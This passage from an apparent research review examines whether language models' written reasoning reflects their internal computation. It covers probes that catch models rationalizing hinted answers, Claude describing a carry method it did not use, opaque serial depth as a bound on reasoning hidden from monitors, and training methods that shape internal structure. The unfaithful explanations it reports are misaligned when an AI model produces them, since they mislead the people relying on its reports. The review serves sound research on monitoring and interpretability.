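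The language model that judged whether traces mentioned a hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned one, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that did. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Models may also lean toward the hinted answer before they write anything. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three models with four to eight billion parameters. For traces that did not explicitly mention the hint, probes given only the activity just before the trace began predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted option. They did so about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did from the complete trace.

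This fits the cover hypothesis, but the probes may partly be detecting uncertainty. A model's answer is easier to change when it is uncertain, and a probe could detect that uncertainty before the model has chosen an option.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had pointed to. The probes were accurate at the start of the trace, fell to near chance in the middle, and were accurate again near the end. The hint stays in the prompt, so the model can read it again when it is about to answer. But the probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model rejected it, so their accuracy does not show that the model used the hint.

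### Replacing a step inside the network

A more direct test is to change the step and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (September 2026) by changing the model's internal activity instead of the text. They used problems that required looking up a chain of two to six facts about invented names, with all the facts in the prompt.

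For example, the prompt might state that Dax's friend is Wug, Wug's teacher is Blick and Fep's teacher is Zorn. When asked who teaches Dax's friend, the model writes "Wug" as its first step and answers "Blick". The researchers then change the first fact so that Dax's friend is Fep, run the model again, and save its activity as it writes "Fep". They then rerun the original prompt and insert the saved activity where the model wrote "Wug". If the model uses the information in that step, its answer should change to "Zorn".

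When the researchers patched layer 8 of Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted name 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% when they inserted the same activity at random positions. Patching the original fact in the prompt, before the model wrote any steps, produced the predicted name 83% of the time, which suggests an upper limit for the method. By this measure, most of the written steps carried information that the model used.

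Replacing "Wug" with "Fep" in the text instead gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their steps, since an edit could lead the model to reread a step it would otherwise have ignored. But patching could also understate this reliance. The patch leaves the word "Wug" in the text and does not change its activity below layer 8, so the model may still get the old name from there. The researchers acknowledge that the model's input differs between the two methods.

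The gap between the methods narrowed from 20.2 percentage points on two-step problems to 6.6 points on six-step problems. The patching result for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, so the gap narrowed because text editing produced the predicted answer less often on longer problems, possibly because a longer chain gives the model more chances to make a mistake after the edit.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. Patching changed its answer to the predicted one 68% of the time on two-step problems but only 30% of the time on six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this as written reasoning turning into narration as the problems get harder. But mistakes could explain part of the drop. If a model always used its steps but got each later lookup right only 80% of the time, changing the first of six steps would lead to the predicted answer 0.8⁵ = 33%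 of the time. Counting how often the model kept its original answer after patching would help distinguish the two explanations.

The model solved only 120 of the 250 problems in the required format, and the study covers just two small models from one family. The 76.9% figure may not apply to ordinary reasoning about mathematics or code, because the problems were artificial and the prompt instructed the model to write every step.

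In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for the attention heads that use written reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B simple arithmetic word problems, once with a prompt that led it to write steps and once with one that led it to answer directly. They then copied the output of attention heads from the first run into the second, at the point just before the model gave its answer.

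Copying the activity of one head at a time made no meaningful difference, but copying a set of heads together made the direct answer more like the one with steps. Random activity did not have this effect. Activity from a different problem had a weaker effect, so the heads must carry something general about answering after written steps as well as the numbers for a particular problem. Disabling the heads caused several kinds of failure at once, including trouble producing numbers and mixing up the example with the problem to solve. The heads therefore seem to have overlapping functions, rather than each step having its own removable part, but this evidence comes from one very small model and 32 problems.

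### Comparing internal activity with the text

Another approach is to compare what the network represents with what it writes as the trace unfolds. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. The method estimates how activity at a given layer usually affects the final layer, at the current token and at later ones, then lists the words that this activity makes the model more likely to write.

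The researchers applied the lens to traces that two existing benchmarks had labelled faithful or unfaithful. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the internal words and the written words changed in more similar ways over the course of faithful traces than in unfaithful ones. This difference was clearest in the middle layers toward the end of the trace.

They also trained a simple classifier, VERITAS, to recognise unfaithful traces from this internal activity. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, where guessing would score 0.5. The best competing method for each model scored about 0.65. The internal activity contains information about faithfulness that is hard to get from the text alone, but the classifier still makes many mistakes. It also learned from the benchmarks' labels, so any errors in those labels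 affect both its training and its score. The method only observes the network, so it can't show that a mismatch between the internal and written words caused the answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest example supporting the cover hypothesis is a calculation short enough to do in one pass. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The model uses one route to estimate the size of the sum and a parallel route to work out its last digit from the 6 and the 9.

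Suppose the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second gives the last digit, 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Only 95 is in that range and ends in 5, so the two results together give the exact answer.

People usually learn a different method, which starts with the ones because the tens depend on the carry. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9 for the tens. When asked how it got 95, Claude described this schoolbook method, including the carried 1, although the researchers had found the two parallel routes instead.

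Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance. If so, human steps shaped what it writes about addition without giving it a matching internal procedure, which would support the cover hypothesis over the carry-over hypothesis.

But Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", a later forward pass could have used the carried 1. The example shows that a model can describe its own computation wrongly, but not that it ignores steps it writes before answering.

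Claude's method is also divided into two routes with different jobs, contrary to the cover hypothesis. A researcher who has found both can explain how they produce 95, so the computation is partly understandable, even though its parts do not match the steps that people learn at school. Someone who looked only for a part that carries digits would miss both routes.

### Problems too long for one forward pass

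Claude can add two-digit numbers in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to write down the carried digit. But if a problem needs more consecutive operations than one pass can perform, Claude has to write down some of the intermediate results and read them back.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of basic operations a model can perform without passing through something readable, such as a written token. A basic operation combines at most two numbers, and parallel operations count only once. Adding eight numbers therefore has a depth of three, because the network can add four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair.

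They calculate that the depth is at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These figures are for the longest text each model accepts, but length makes little difference. Doubling it adds only 20 to the larger model's maximum depth.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

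depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the network holds for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With L = 60, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling d adds only 240 to the depth, while doubling L doubles it.

A model's opaque serial depth rises much faster if the model passes its internal activity from one step to the next instead of writing tokens. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth by about a thousand, and the argument that long reasoning must appear in the text would no longer hold. But an ordinary model can learn to compress several written steps into one pass without increasing its opaque serial depth, because the network has the same layers as before.

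The measure also doesn't show how many human-sized steps fit into a pass. A depth of 11,662 doesn't mean 11,662 additions or lookups, and a model may have learned to use only a small part of the available depth. So a researcher has to test whether the model can solve the problem without writing out steps.

### When the need for text protects faithfulness

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes a test of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics questions that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, and others were puzzles. In one puzzle, a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. According to an email, adding 4 to the original length gives the target answer. The model has to work out 8 + 3 = 11 and then 11 + 4 = 15.

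METR first measured how well each model could solve the clues without writing any reasoning. The three clues it had copied from an earlier Anthropic evaluation were so easy that every model could use them without writing anything out. For clues that models could not solve without writing, METR examined 21,272 responses and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

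Like the experiment with fresh contexts, this suggests that models show more of their reasoning when information has to pass through the text. METR counted a response as faithful if it either showed the main steps or mentioned the clue. Models were not reliably faithful, even on hard clues, under a stricter standard that required them to acknowledge using the clue. For example, a response might work out that the pasta was 11 inches long without explaining why pasta was relevant. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them more likely to disclose that they were doing so.

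When a model can solve a problem in one pass, as with most hints and the sum of 36 and 59, it doesn't need written steps, so they may not carry the answer. A model may also need the text less than the number of steps suggests, because it may have a shorter route, like the transformer in Wang, Nichani and colleagues' proof.

A result that has to pass through the text may still be written in a form that people can't understand. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model originally learned it from human text, even if later training makes the traces garbled. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate opaque serial depth before training begins. A low depth therefore limits how much sequential reasoning can happen out of sight, but it doesn't guarantee that the visible text makes sense or that its steps are correct. Puduppully and colleagues' small models often reached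 right answers through invalid steps on longer problems.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a readable token shows the computation at only one point. If a model writes "11" and the next pass uses it, a reader knows one value that led to the answer, but not how the network produced that value or how it used it afterwards.

The protection also depends on how developers build future models. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause is unclear, but greater computational depth could be part of it, since it would let Astra do more before it has to write anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times that of the models just before Astra.

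## What remains inside when the written steps are taken away

Carry-over and offloading make different predictions about a model that can't write anything before its answer. If decomposition training only offloaded structure into the text, the model should no longer compute intermediate results in order. If it still does, that structure must be inside the network.

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) gradually shortens the written steps while continuing to train the model. Forbidding the steps all at once would be a poor test, because a model that has always written them might fail only because the format is new. However, the result shows the internal structure that a model develops during this training, which may not have existed while it was still writing out its steps.

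### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng and his co-authors taught multiplication to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. For 37 × 48, the steps are the two rows of long multiplication, 37 × 8 = 296 and 37 × 40 = 1,480, which add up to 1,776. They wrote every number in the training text backwards, units first, to make the digits easier to predict. The model first learned to write all the steps, and they then deleted the steps from the training text, starting from the left.

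| Tokens deleted | What the model learns to write for 37 × 48 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 9 2 + 0 8 4 1 = 6 7 7 1 |
| 1 | 9 2 + 0 8 4 1 = 6 7 7 1 |
| 4 | 0 8 4 1 = 6 7 7 1 |
| 8 | = 6 7 7 1 |

At every stage, training minimises

−log P(remaining steps, answer | question)

By the last stage, no written steps remain, so the training objective is the same as in answer-only training. The two models differ only in their weights at the start of this stage.

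The procedure is delicate. The researchers deleted eight tokens per pass through the data, and training on seven-digit numbers failed when they deleted 16. They also had to reset the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, after each deletion, and delete a few extra tokens about 2% of the time to make the move to the next stage less abrupt. Deleting from the right worked much worse. They suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones and leave the network few positions at which to compute them. Even with the full procedure, one of two nine-digit runs failed, although the two differed only in their random seed.

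When it worked, it worked very well:

| Digits in each number | Answer-only | Steps written out | Steps gradually deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The written steps for a nine-digit problem take about 246 tokens, but the model has only 12 layers, so it can't use a separate layer for each token.

Answer-only training can sometimes teach a model to multiply. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps, after training on a mixture of short and long multiplication problems.

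Even when a model fitted the current stage perfectly, its error rose sharply when another token was removed, and in the seven-digit run accuracy briefly fell to zero before recovering. Offloading would lead us to expect this, because a network that already computed the missing step internally should have had a smaller rise in error. But part of the rise must come from the change of format, since the model has to stop writing a token that it has always written first.

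### Which products each digit needs

To see what a network must do without the text, it helps to work out an answer digit by digit. Number the digits from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. The sum for column k is

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

Adding the carry from the previous column gives a running value, ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁. The answer digit is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the next carry, rₖ, is the number left after dropping that digit.

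For 37 × 48, a₀ = 7, a₁ = 3, b₀ = 8 and b₁ = 4:

| Answer digit | Products in its column | Running value | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 3 × 8 + 7 × 4 = 52 | 52 + 5 = 57 | 7 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tens digit of the answer depends on the two products in its own column and, through the carry, on the product of the units digits. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit of the answer from the right depends on ten products and the seventh on all 16.

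### How a network multiplies without writing the steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the smallest network they found that learns multiplication when the written steps are gradually deleted during training, but fails when trained on answers alone (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*). The network has two layers with four attention heads each. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 four-digit problems, and it reached 100% accuracy with gradual deletion and under 1% with answers alone. A 12-layer network trained only on answers did no better.

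In the successful network, heads in the first layer attend to one digit from each number and store information about the pair at the current token. Heads in the second layer then attend to the earlier tokens that hold the pairs they need. The hundreds digit, for instance, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the carry. To produce it, the second layer attends to b₀, where the first layer attended to a₂ and b₀, and to b₂, where the first layer attended to the other two pairs. It also attends to the first digit of the answer, where the first layer attended to the pairs for the tens column.

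The model therefore stores some of this information at answer digits it has already written. It still writes its answer over eight forward passes, starting with the units, so it doesn't have to do the whole computation in one pass when the written steps are removed. The answer-only network could also have spread its computation over these passes, but it did not.

A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit. Bai and colleagues show that these outputs form clusters within clusters, where one digit determines the cluster and the other determines the position inside it. The output therefore identifies the pair of digits, but some other component still has to multiply them, for example to get 24 from 3 and 8, and the analysis does not isolate that component.

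The network also arranges the ten digits in a regular shape. Near its output, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, and the two pentagons are stacked into a prism with each digit opposite the one that differs from it by five. Six wave-like functions of the digit n describe the arrangement:

1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ

Waves that repeat every ten, five or two steps suit this task because an answer digit is a remainder after division by ten. At the final layer, the six functions explained a median of 99% of the variation between digits. They explained 84% in the network's input representations, which is less striking because six such functions would explain about 56% of the variation in a random pattern over ten digits. The answer-only network showed no obvious pattern.

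### What the answer-only network fails to learn

The answer-only network got about 81% of individual digits right but almost never a whole product. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never mastered the other four digits.

Bai and colleagues confirmed the gap in two ways. They swapped single digits in the question and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the answer-only network, swapping some of the question digits had no effect on the middle answer digits, even though the correct values depend on them. They also trained linear probes to predict the running value ĉₖ, and the errors were much larger for the answer-only network than for the network trained with gradual deletion.

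They conclude that the answer-only network gets stuck in a solution that lacks these long-range connections. A likely reason is that a nearly complete method for computing a middle digit scores little better than a guess. If a network combines only nine of the ten products it needs, the last digit of the total will usually be wrong.

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the long-range connections come from the layout, not from multiplication itself. When the products of binary digits are placed on a two-dimensional grid, every operation involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of up to six binary digits and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 digits without error. But the grid supplies all the products in advance, and the network trained on intermediate states of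 the correct procedure, so this is another case of learning from steps, with a layout that makes each step easy.

### Structure that doesn't match the steps

Some of Bai and colleagues' findings support the idea that what a network learns from written steps remains after the steps are removed. When it answers directly, the network trained with steps computes something close to the running value, while a network of the same design trained without them does not. A person can also follow the step-trained network's method and identify which earlier tokens hold the information for each digit.

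But the steps in the training text went row by row, while the network's running values go column by column. For 37 × 48, the important value in the tens column is 57, which doesn't appear in the written numbers 296, 1,480 and 1,776. Some people also multiply by columns, but the network stores the products for the hundreds digit beside unrelated digits of the question and represents digits as points on a prism, which nobody would do on paper. A researcher who searched this network only for the rows it had learned to write could have missed how it works.

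The written rows were not essential either. Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer network without them, penalizing it when simple readouts from two attention heads failed to predict the running value. It reached 99% accuracy and developed a similar pattern of storing and retrieving pairs, along with a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. The pattern may therefore be necessary for a small transformer to do this task, however it is trained.

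The main comparison is between a network that can multiply and one that can't. A better control would be an answer-only network that had learned to multiply from a mixture of short and long problems. Bai and colleagues also didn't disable any heads to see which digits failed. The same few heads handle many pairs, which looks like reuse, but removing one might damage most of the answer.

Answer-only training can produce ordered steps in some networks. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model on chains of one to five additions and subtractions modulo 23, with no written steps. When each problem listed its operations in the order of calculation, the model solved all new problems of those lengths and 99% of those with six operations. Activation patching showed that each intermediate result fed into the next.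 When the researchers changed the early numbers but kept an intermediate result the same, the effect of the patch faded from that point on, as expected if later steps use only that result.

The ordered computation depended on how the problem was laid out. When the operations were shuffled, the model learned a shortcut that combined the numbers directly and failed when a problem subtracted a variable. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in leading language models of the time. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) concludes that models answering arithmetic problems directly may not always go through the steps.

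### Readable steps that training erased

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to put the steps in chosen places inside the network. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, they first trained a teacher model to write out its steps. From each layer, they then took the internal activity at one point in the written steps, choosing later points for higher layers. One network, the emulator, learned to predict this activity from the question alone, and another learned to answer from the activity. On five-digit multiplication, this raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 2% to 96%.

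For school word problems, the emulator also learned to label each piece of activity with the matching word or number from the steps, so the researchers could translate its internal states back into text. At first the translations resembled the teacher's steps, and the combined system got 9.4% of problems right. The researchers then trained the whole system on final answers alone. Accuracy rose to 21.9%, but the translations no longer made sense. When the researchers froze the emulator during this stage, accuracy reached only 13.0%.

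So even when a network starts with internal states that match human steps, training on answers can replace them with states that produce more accurate answers but are harder to interpret. But the labels are only one way to read the network, and probes might still have found the intermediate values.

### Two proofs with different networks at the end

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradual deletion can work on a task called k-parity. The input is a list of n random values, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of them, and the network isn't told which k.

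With n = 30 and k = 16, there are more than 145 million possible sets. A guess that is wrong about even one position gives a product unrelated to the answer, so the network can't improve its guess gradually. The steps make the problem much easier by multiplying the hidden values in pairs, then multiplying those results in pairs, and so on. To learn one of the first steps, the network only has to find the right pair among 435 possible pairs.

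The proof uses log₂ k layers and log₂ k training stages, or four of each when k = 16. Each stage blanks out another level of the steps, until the network goes from question to answer in one forward pass. The number of examples per stage has to grow slightly faster than n², where n is the length of the list, so doubling n requires a little over four times as many. Without intermediate steps, no method that learns from limited-precision gradients can do meaningfully better than guessing if the number of examples and updates it uses is polynomial in n.

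The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Training changes only the attention weights, and rounds them to whole numbers after each update.
- A fixed function does the multiplication. It turns the average of two values into their product, giving +1 when they match and −1 when they differ.
- Fixed gates assign each level of the steps to one layer, and a special mask lets each position attend only to lower levels.
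- The deleted steps leave blank positions behind, which the network can use as working space, much like filler tokens.

In a test with four layers, each layer attended to the correct pairs at its own level, as carry-over predicts, and the network solved every validation problem. But the gates already fixed which level each layer would compute, so the proof can't show that training would find this arrangement by itself. It does show that the network can keep the sample-efficiency advantage of learning from written steps after those steps are removed.

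*Learning through Internalization* proves a similar result for a single-layer network. The values are 0 or 1, and the network must determine whether the hidden values contain an odd number of 1s. While it writes steps, it updates the result one value at a time. After the last written step is deleted, it adds up all the hidden values at once, and a fixed function determines whether the total is odd. Both networks learned from written steps and answer perfectly, but only Huang and colleagues' network still computes intermediate results.

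Experiments in the same paper suggest that ordinary training can also produce networks that don't use a separate layer for each step. The networks had to track a counter that returns to zero after reaching a set size. Some networks with only one layer succeeded after the written steps were gradually deleted. Among networks with roughly the same number of parameters, wider ones succeeded more often than deeper ones. Networks with 25 layers did poorly at 25 updates, even though they had a layer for each update.

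Counters of prime size, such as 11 and 13, were also harder than counters of size 14, 15 or 16. The researchers conjecture that this is because a network can split other counters into smaller ones. For example, it could track a counter of size 12 as one of size 4 and one of size 3. This decomposition would differ from the sequence of updates in the training text.

The networks also learned something less general than the written procedure. Networks that wrote out their steps almost always handled inputs weighted towards larger numbers. As training removed the steps, accuracy on these inputs fell, even in runs that stayed nearly perfect on familiar inputs. Training on a mixture of full and shortened traces helped, because the same network could then answer directly or write out all its steps, and it handled unfamiliar inputs better when it wrote the steps.

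### From multiplication to open-ended work

Gradual deletion is much less successful on word problems written for people. Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, solved 38% of grade-school problems after answer-only training, 51% after gradual deletion and 68% when it wrote its steps. For the smaller Phi-3, the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%, so gradual deletion kept almost none of the benefit of written steps. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) report in *LoRi* that such methods still often do worse than written steps, although their own comes close.

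These word problems are simple compared with most human work. Their steps are short equations and each answer is one number, but people can still solve them in more than one way. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, a solver may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. Deng and colleagues' emulator could not predict which order the teacher would use, and the average of the two corresponding internal states matches neither. Letting the emulator represent several ways to solve a problem raised accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%.

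Multiplication avoids this difficulty because the training text allows only one sequence of steps for each problem. Parity also has a fixed hierarchy, which determines the steps to delete at each stage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that language models would need a rule of thumb instead. None of these experiments tests whether the less predictable steps of open-ended work, such as planning a research project or debugging a program, leave a recognisable structure inside a network.

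## Training the internal computation itself to follow a decomposition

Deng and colleagues' emulator began with internal states that people could read, but lost them once training scored only the final answer. Training on written steps doesn't prevent this loss, because it scores only the text. Researchers can instead score the network's internal activity or its connections. Some methods specify each subtask and where the network should compute it. Others train the network to form separate parts without specifying what each part should do.

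### Swapping a sum between two problems

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned activation patching into a training method called interchange intervention training. A researcher normally patches a finished network to find out whether some place in it holds the sum. Here, the patching happens during training, and the weights change until that place does hold the sum. For (a + b) × c modulo 23, the procedure is:

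1. Write the task as an algorithm with named variables. This one first computes S = a + b, then S × c.
2. Assign S to a place in the network, such as a block of neurons in a middle layer.
3. Pick two problems. The base is (9 + 17) × 6, where S is 3 and the answer is 18. The source is (4 + 11) × 2, where S is 15 and the answer is 7.
4. Run the algorithm on the base, but with S from the source. This gives 15 × 6 = 90, which is 21 modulo 23.
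5. Run the network on the source and save the activity at the place assigned to S. Then run it on the base with the saved activity inserted there.
6. Adjust the weights so that the network answers 21.

Neither problem has 21 as its answer, so the network has to combine information from both. If the assigned place held only the source's first number, 4, the result would be (4 + 17) × 6, which is 11 modulo 23, and training would correct it.

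The loss adds up the errors over pairs of a base b and a source s:

Σ Loss(C(b; S ← S(s)), N(b; h ← h(s)))

C is the algorithm, N is the network and h is the activity at the place assigned to S. The arrow means "replace with the value from the source". In the example, the loss could be −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to 21. The loss is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. The 11,638 problems form about 135 million ordered pairs, so a researcher would train on a sample of them.

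Each correction trains the early layers, through the source run, to put a usable sum in the assigned place, and the later layers, through the base run, to use whatever sum is there. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, swaps at that place have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Otherwise, a researcher can report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

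Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that always correctly reports whether two inputs are both true. They assigned one of its two internal units to each input, but each unit also responded weakly to the other input, and 6 of the 32 possible swaps gave the wrong result. A single training update corrected all six by strengthening the main connections, without changing the unwanted ones. So even perfect swap accuracy doesn't prove that two parts are completely separate.

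### A readable value is not always a useful one

Their first full test used images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit determines where the answer is: the top right for 0 to 3, the bottom left for 4 to 6, and the bottom right for 7 to 9. The training images left out some digits in some positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, to test whether the network would learn a general rule. Each row of the table is a version of the same image-recognition network.

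| Training | Correct answers on the test | Test swaps that match the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Answers, plus probes for the four digits | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Swaps within the same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Extra images made by exchanging digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |

The version with probes is the closest internal counterpart to training on written steps. Training rewarded it for keeping each digit readable at the assigned place, but it did no better on the test than the answer-only version. A similar reward did help Bai and colleagues' multiplication network, though the test problems were like those it had trained on. Probes also helped a little when Geiger and colleagues combined them with swaps, raising accuracy to 96.0%.

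Swaps between positions were essential. They might move a 2 from the bottom left to the top right, where no training image had one, so the network learned to represent digits the same way in all four positions. Csordás and colleagues' networks did not develop this kind of reuse on their own. But adding images with exchanged digits worked almost as well, so much of the improvement may have come from seeing more combinations.

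The gains were smaller when a network had to follow commands on a grid. Swaps raised accuracy on new combinations of size and shape from 42% to 66%, but raised accuracy on action sequences of unfamiliar length only from 6% to 10%. Adding probes raised the accuracy on those sequences to 26%.

The third test gave the clearest evidence that a model can answer correctly without having the intended internal structure. BERT, a pretrained language model, had to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. When trained with extra examples made by exchanging phrases, it answered perfectly but scored very low on swaps. With interchange intervention training, it came close to 100% on both. The first version may have kept the intermediate result somewhere else or used a different method, and nobody could have told which from its answers.

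In these tests, the method improved accuracy. It requires extra runs of the network, and someone has to know an algorithm for the task and specify its structure. The results also depend on which layer is chosen. In BERT, the method worked best from layer 6 onward, while in the image network it was ineffective in layers near the output. A person's algorithm may also differ from the one that suits the network. If Bai and colleagues had assigned a place in their network to each row of long multiplication, they might have prevented it from learning the column-by-column method it found.

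### Work done outside the assigned parts

Interchange intervention training tests only the parts of the network that researchers have assigned to steps in the decomposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *INTERPBENCH* that the rest of the network can still influence the answer.

Suppose that part A of a network holds the sum and part C holds the multiplier, as assigned. Two unassigned parts, P and Q, each work out the whole answer by multiplying first, and the network combines all four:

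output = A × C + P − Q

| Run, with (9 + 17) × 6 as the base | A | C | P | Q | Output modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| A from the source | 15 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| C from the source | 3 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| P from the source | 3 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 7 |

The first three outputs match the algorithm's, so the training loss is zero. The fourth should be 18, but training never includes that swap. It is equally accurate to say that this network takes its answer from P, because A × C and Q cancel out in an ordinary run.

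Gupta and colleagues' remedy, strict interchange intervention training, also swaps unassigned parts and penalises any change in the answer:

Σ Loss(y, N(b; u ← u(s)))

Here u is the activity of an unassigned part, and y is the correct answer to the base problem. Replacing P's 18 with the source's 7 should leave the answer at 18, so the invented network would now have a large loss.

They compared the two versions on small transformers trained to carry out 16 simple programs. After training, all the networks matched their programs on every validation swap of an assigned part. Swapping unassigned parts often changed the answer too in networks trained with the original method, but had little effect in the strict networks. Strict training did not reduce accuracy. Most networks took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor.

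As in the cover hypothesis, but inside the network, the assigned places can hold correct intermediate values while other parts do some of the computation. Strict training makes this much harder but doesn't rule it out. An unassigned part can still contribute to the output, as long as it adds the same constant for every problem. This may be why Gupta and colleagues found an effect when they set unassigned parts to zero but not when they set them to their average activity. The penalty also covers only the kinds of problem used in training. Within an assigned part, which may be a whole MLP, the computation can take any form.

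Each of these networks performs a single task. A general language model needs its other parts for other tasks, and strict training would have to keep all of those parts from affecting the sum without damaging their other work.

Networks with a known structure are also useful for testing tools for finding structure. On the strict networks, a method that learns masks over components was significantly worse at finding the true circuit than one that removes connections one at a time and measures the effect. Gupta and colleagues suspect that strict training disadvantaged the mask method by leaving it very small gradients to learn from. Researchers comparing models trained with and without steps could first test their tool on a network like these.

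### Penalties on the wiring

Training can penalise a network's wiring without specifying an algorithm for the network to follow. Filan and colleagues, whose n-cut measures how cleanly a network divides into clusters, also tried training networks to divide more cleanly. The n-cut is awkward to train on directly because it depends on a choice of clusters, so they used a related quantity, the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the network's connections. They penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues, because a network is easy to divide into k groups when the k-th smallest is low.

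Ten networks trained this way on small images of digits divided more cleanly than ten ordinary ones and lost little accuracy. But these networks had only three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and calculating eigenvalues takes a lot of computation for large networks.

Another method takes less compute because it adjusts the network's connections only once, before training. The researcher randomly assigns each neuron one of c tags, then multiplies the strength of connections between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and that of connections between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). With four tags and β = 0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 2.5, which keeps the average connection strength the same. This method also produced cleaner clusters with little loss of accuracy.

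Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, gives every neuron a position in space and makes long connections expensive:

penalty = λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

The penalty on each connection is its length d times the size of its weight w, scaled by λ. Training minimizes this penalty together with the task error, so a high λ shortens connections but reduces accuracy. The method also moves neurons when this shortens their connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together. In small networks trained on formulas and simple classification tasks, people could see the resulting modules in a drawing of the network.

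None of these penalties refers to a subtask, so the clusters need not match one. In 2025, Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a different clusterability penalty. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) report in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that these clusters did not reliably become more specialised than groups of neurons in ordinary networks.

### Modules that compete for inputs

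Rossigneux and Haroun therefore left the weights alone and trained the network to use different modules for different inputs. They divided a layer's neurons into four equal groups. For each image, only the most active group passes its output on, and the network sets the others to zero. In a refined version, the groups also compete for neurons, so their sizes can differ. The training loss is

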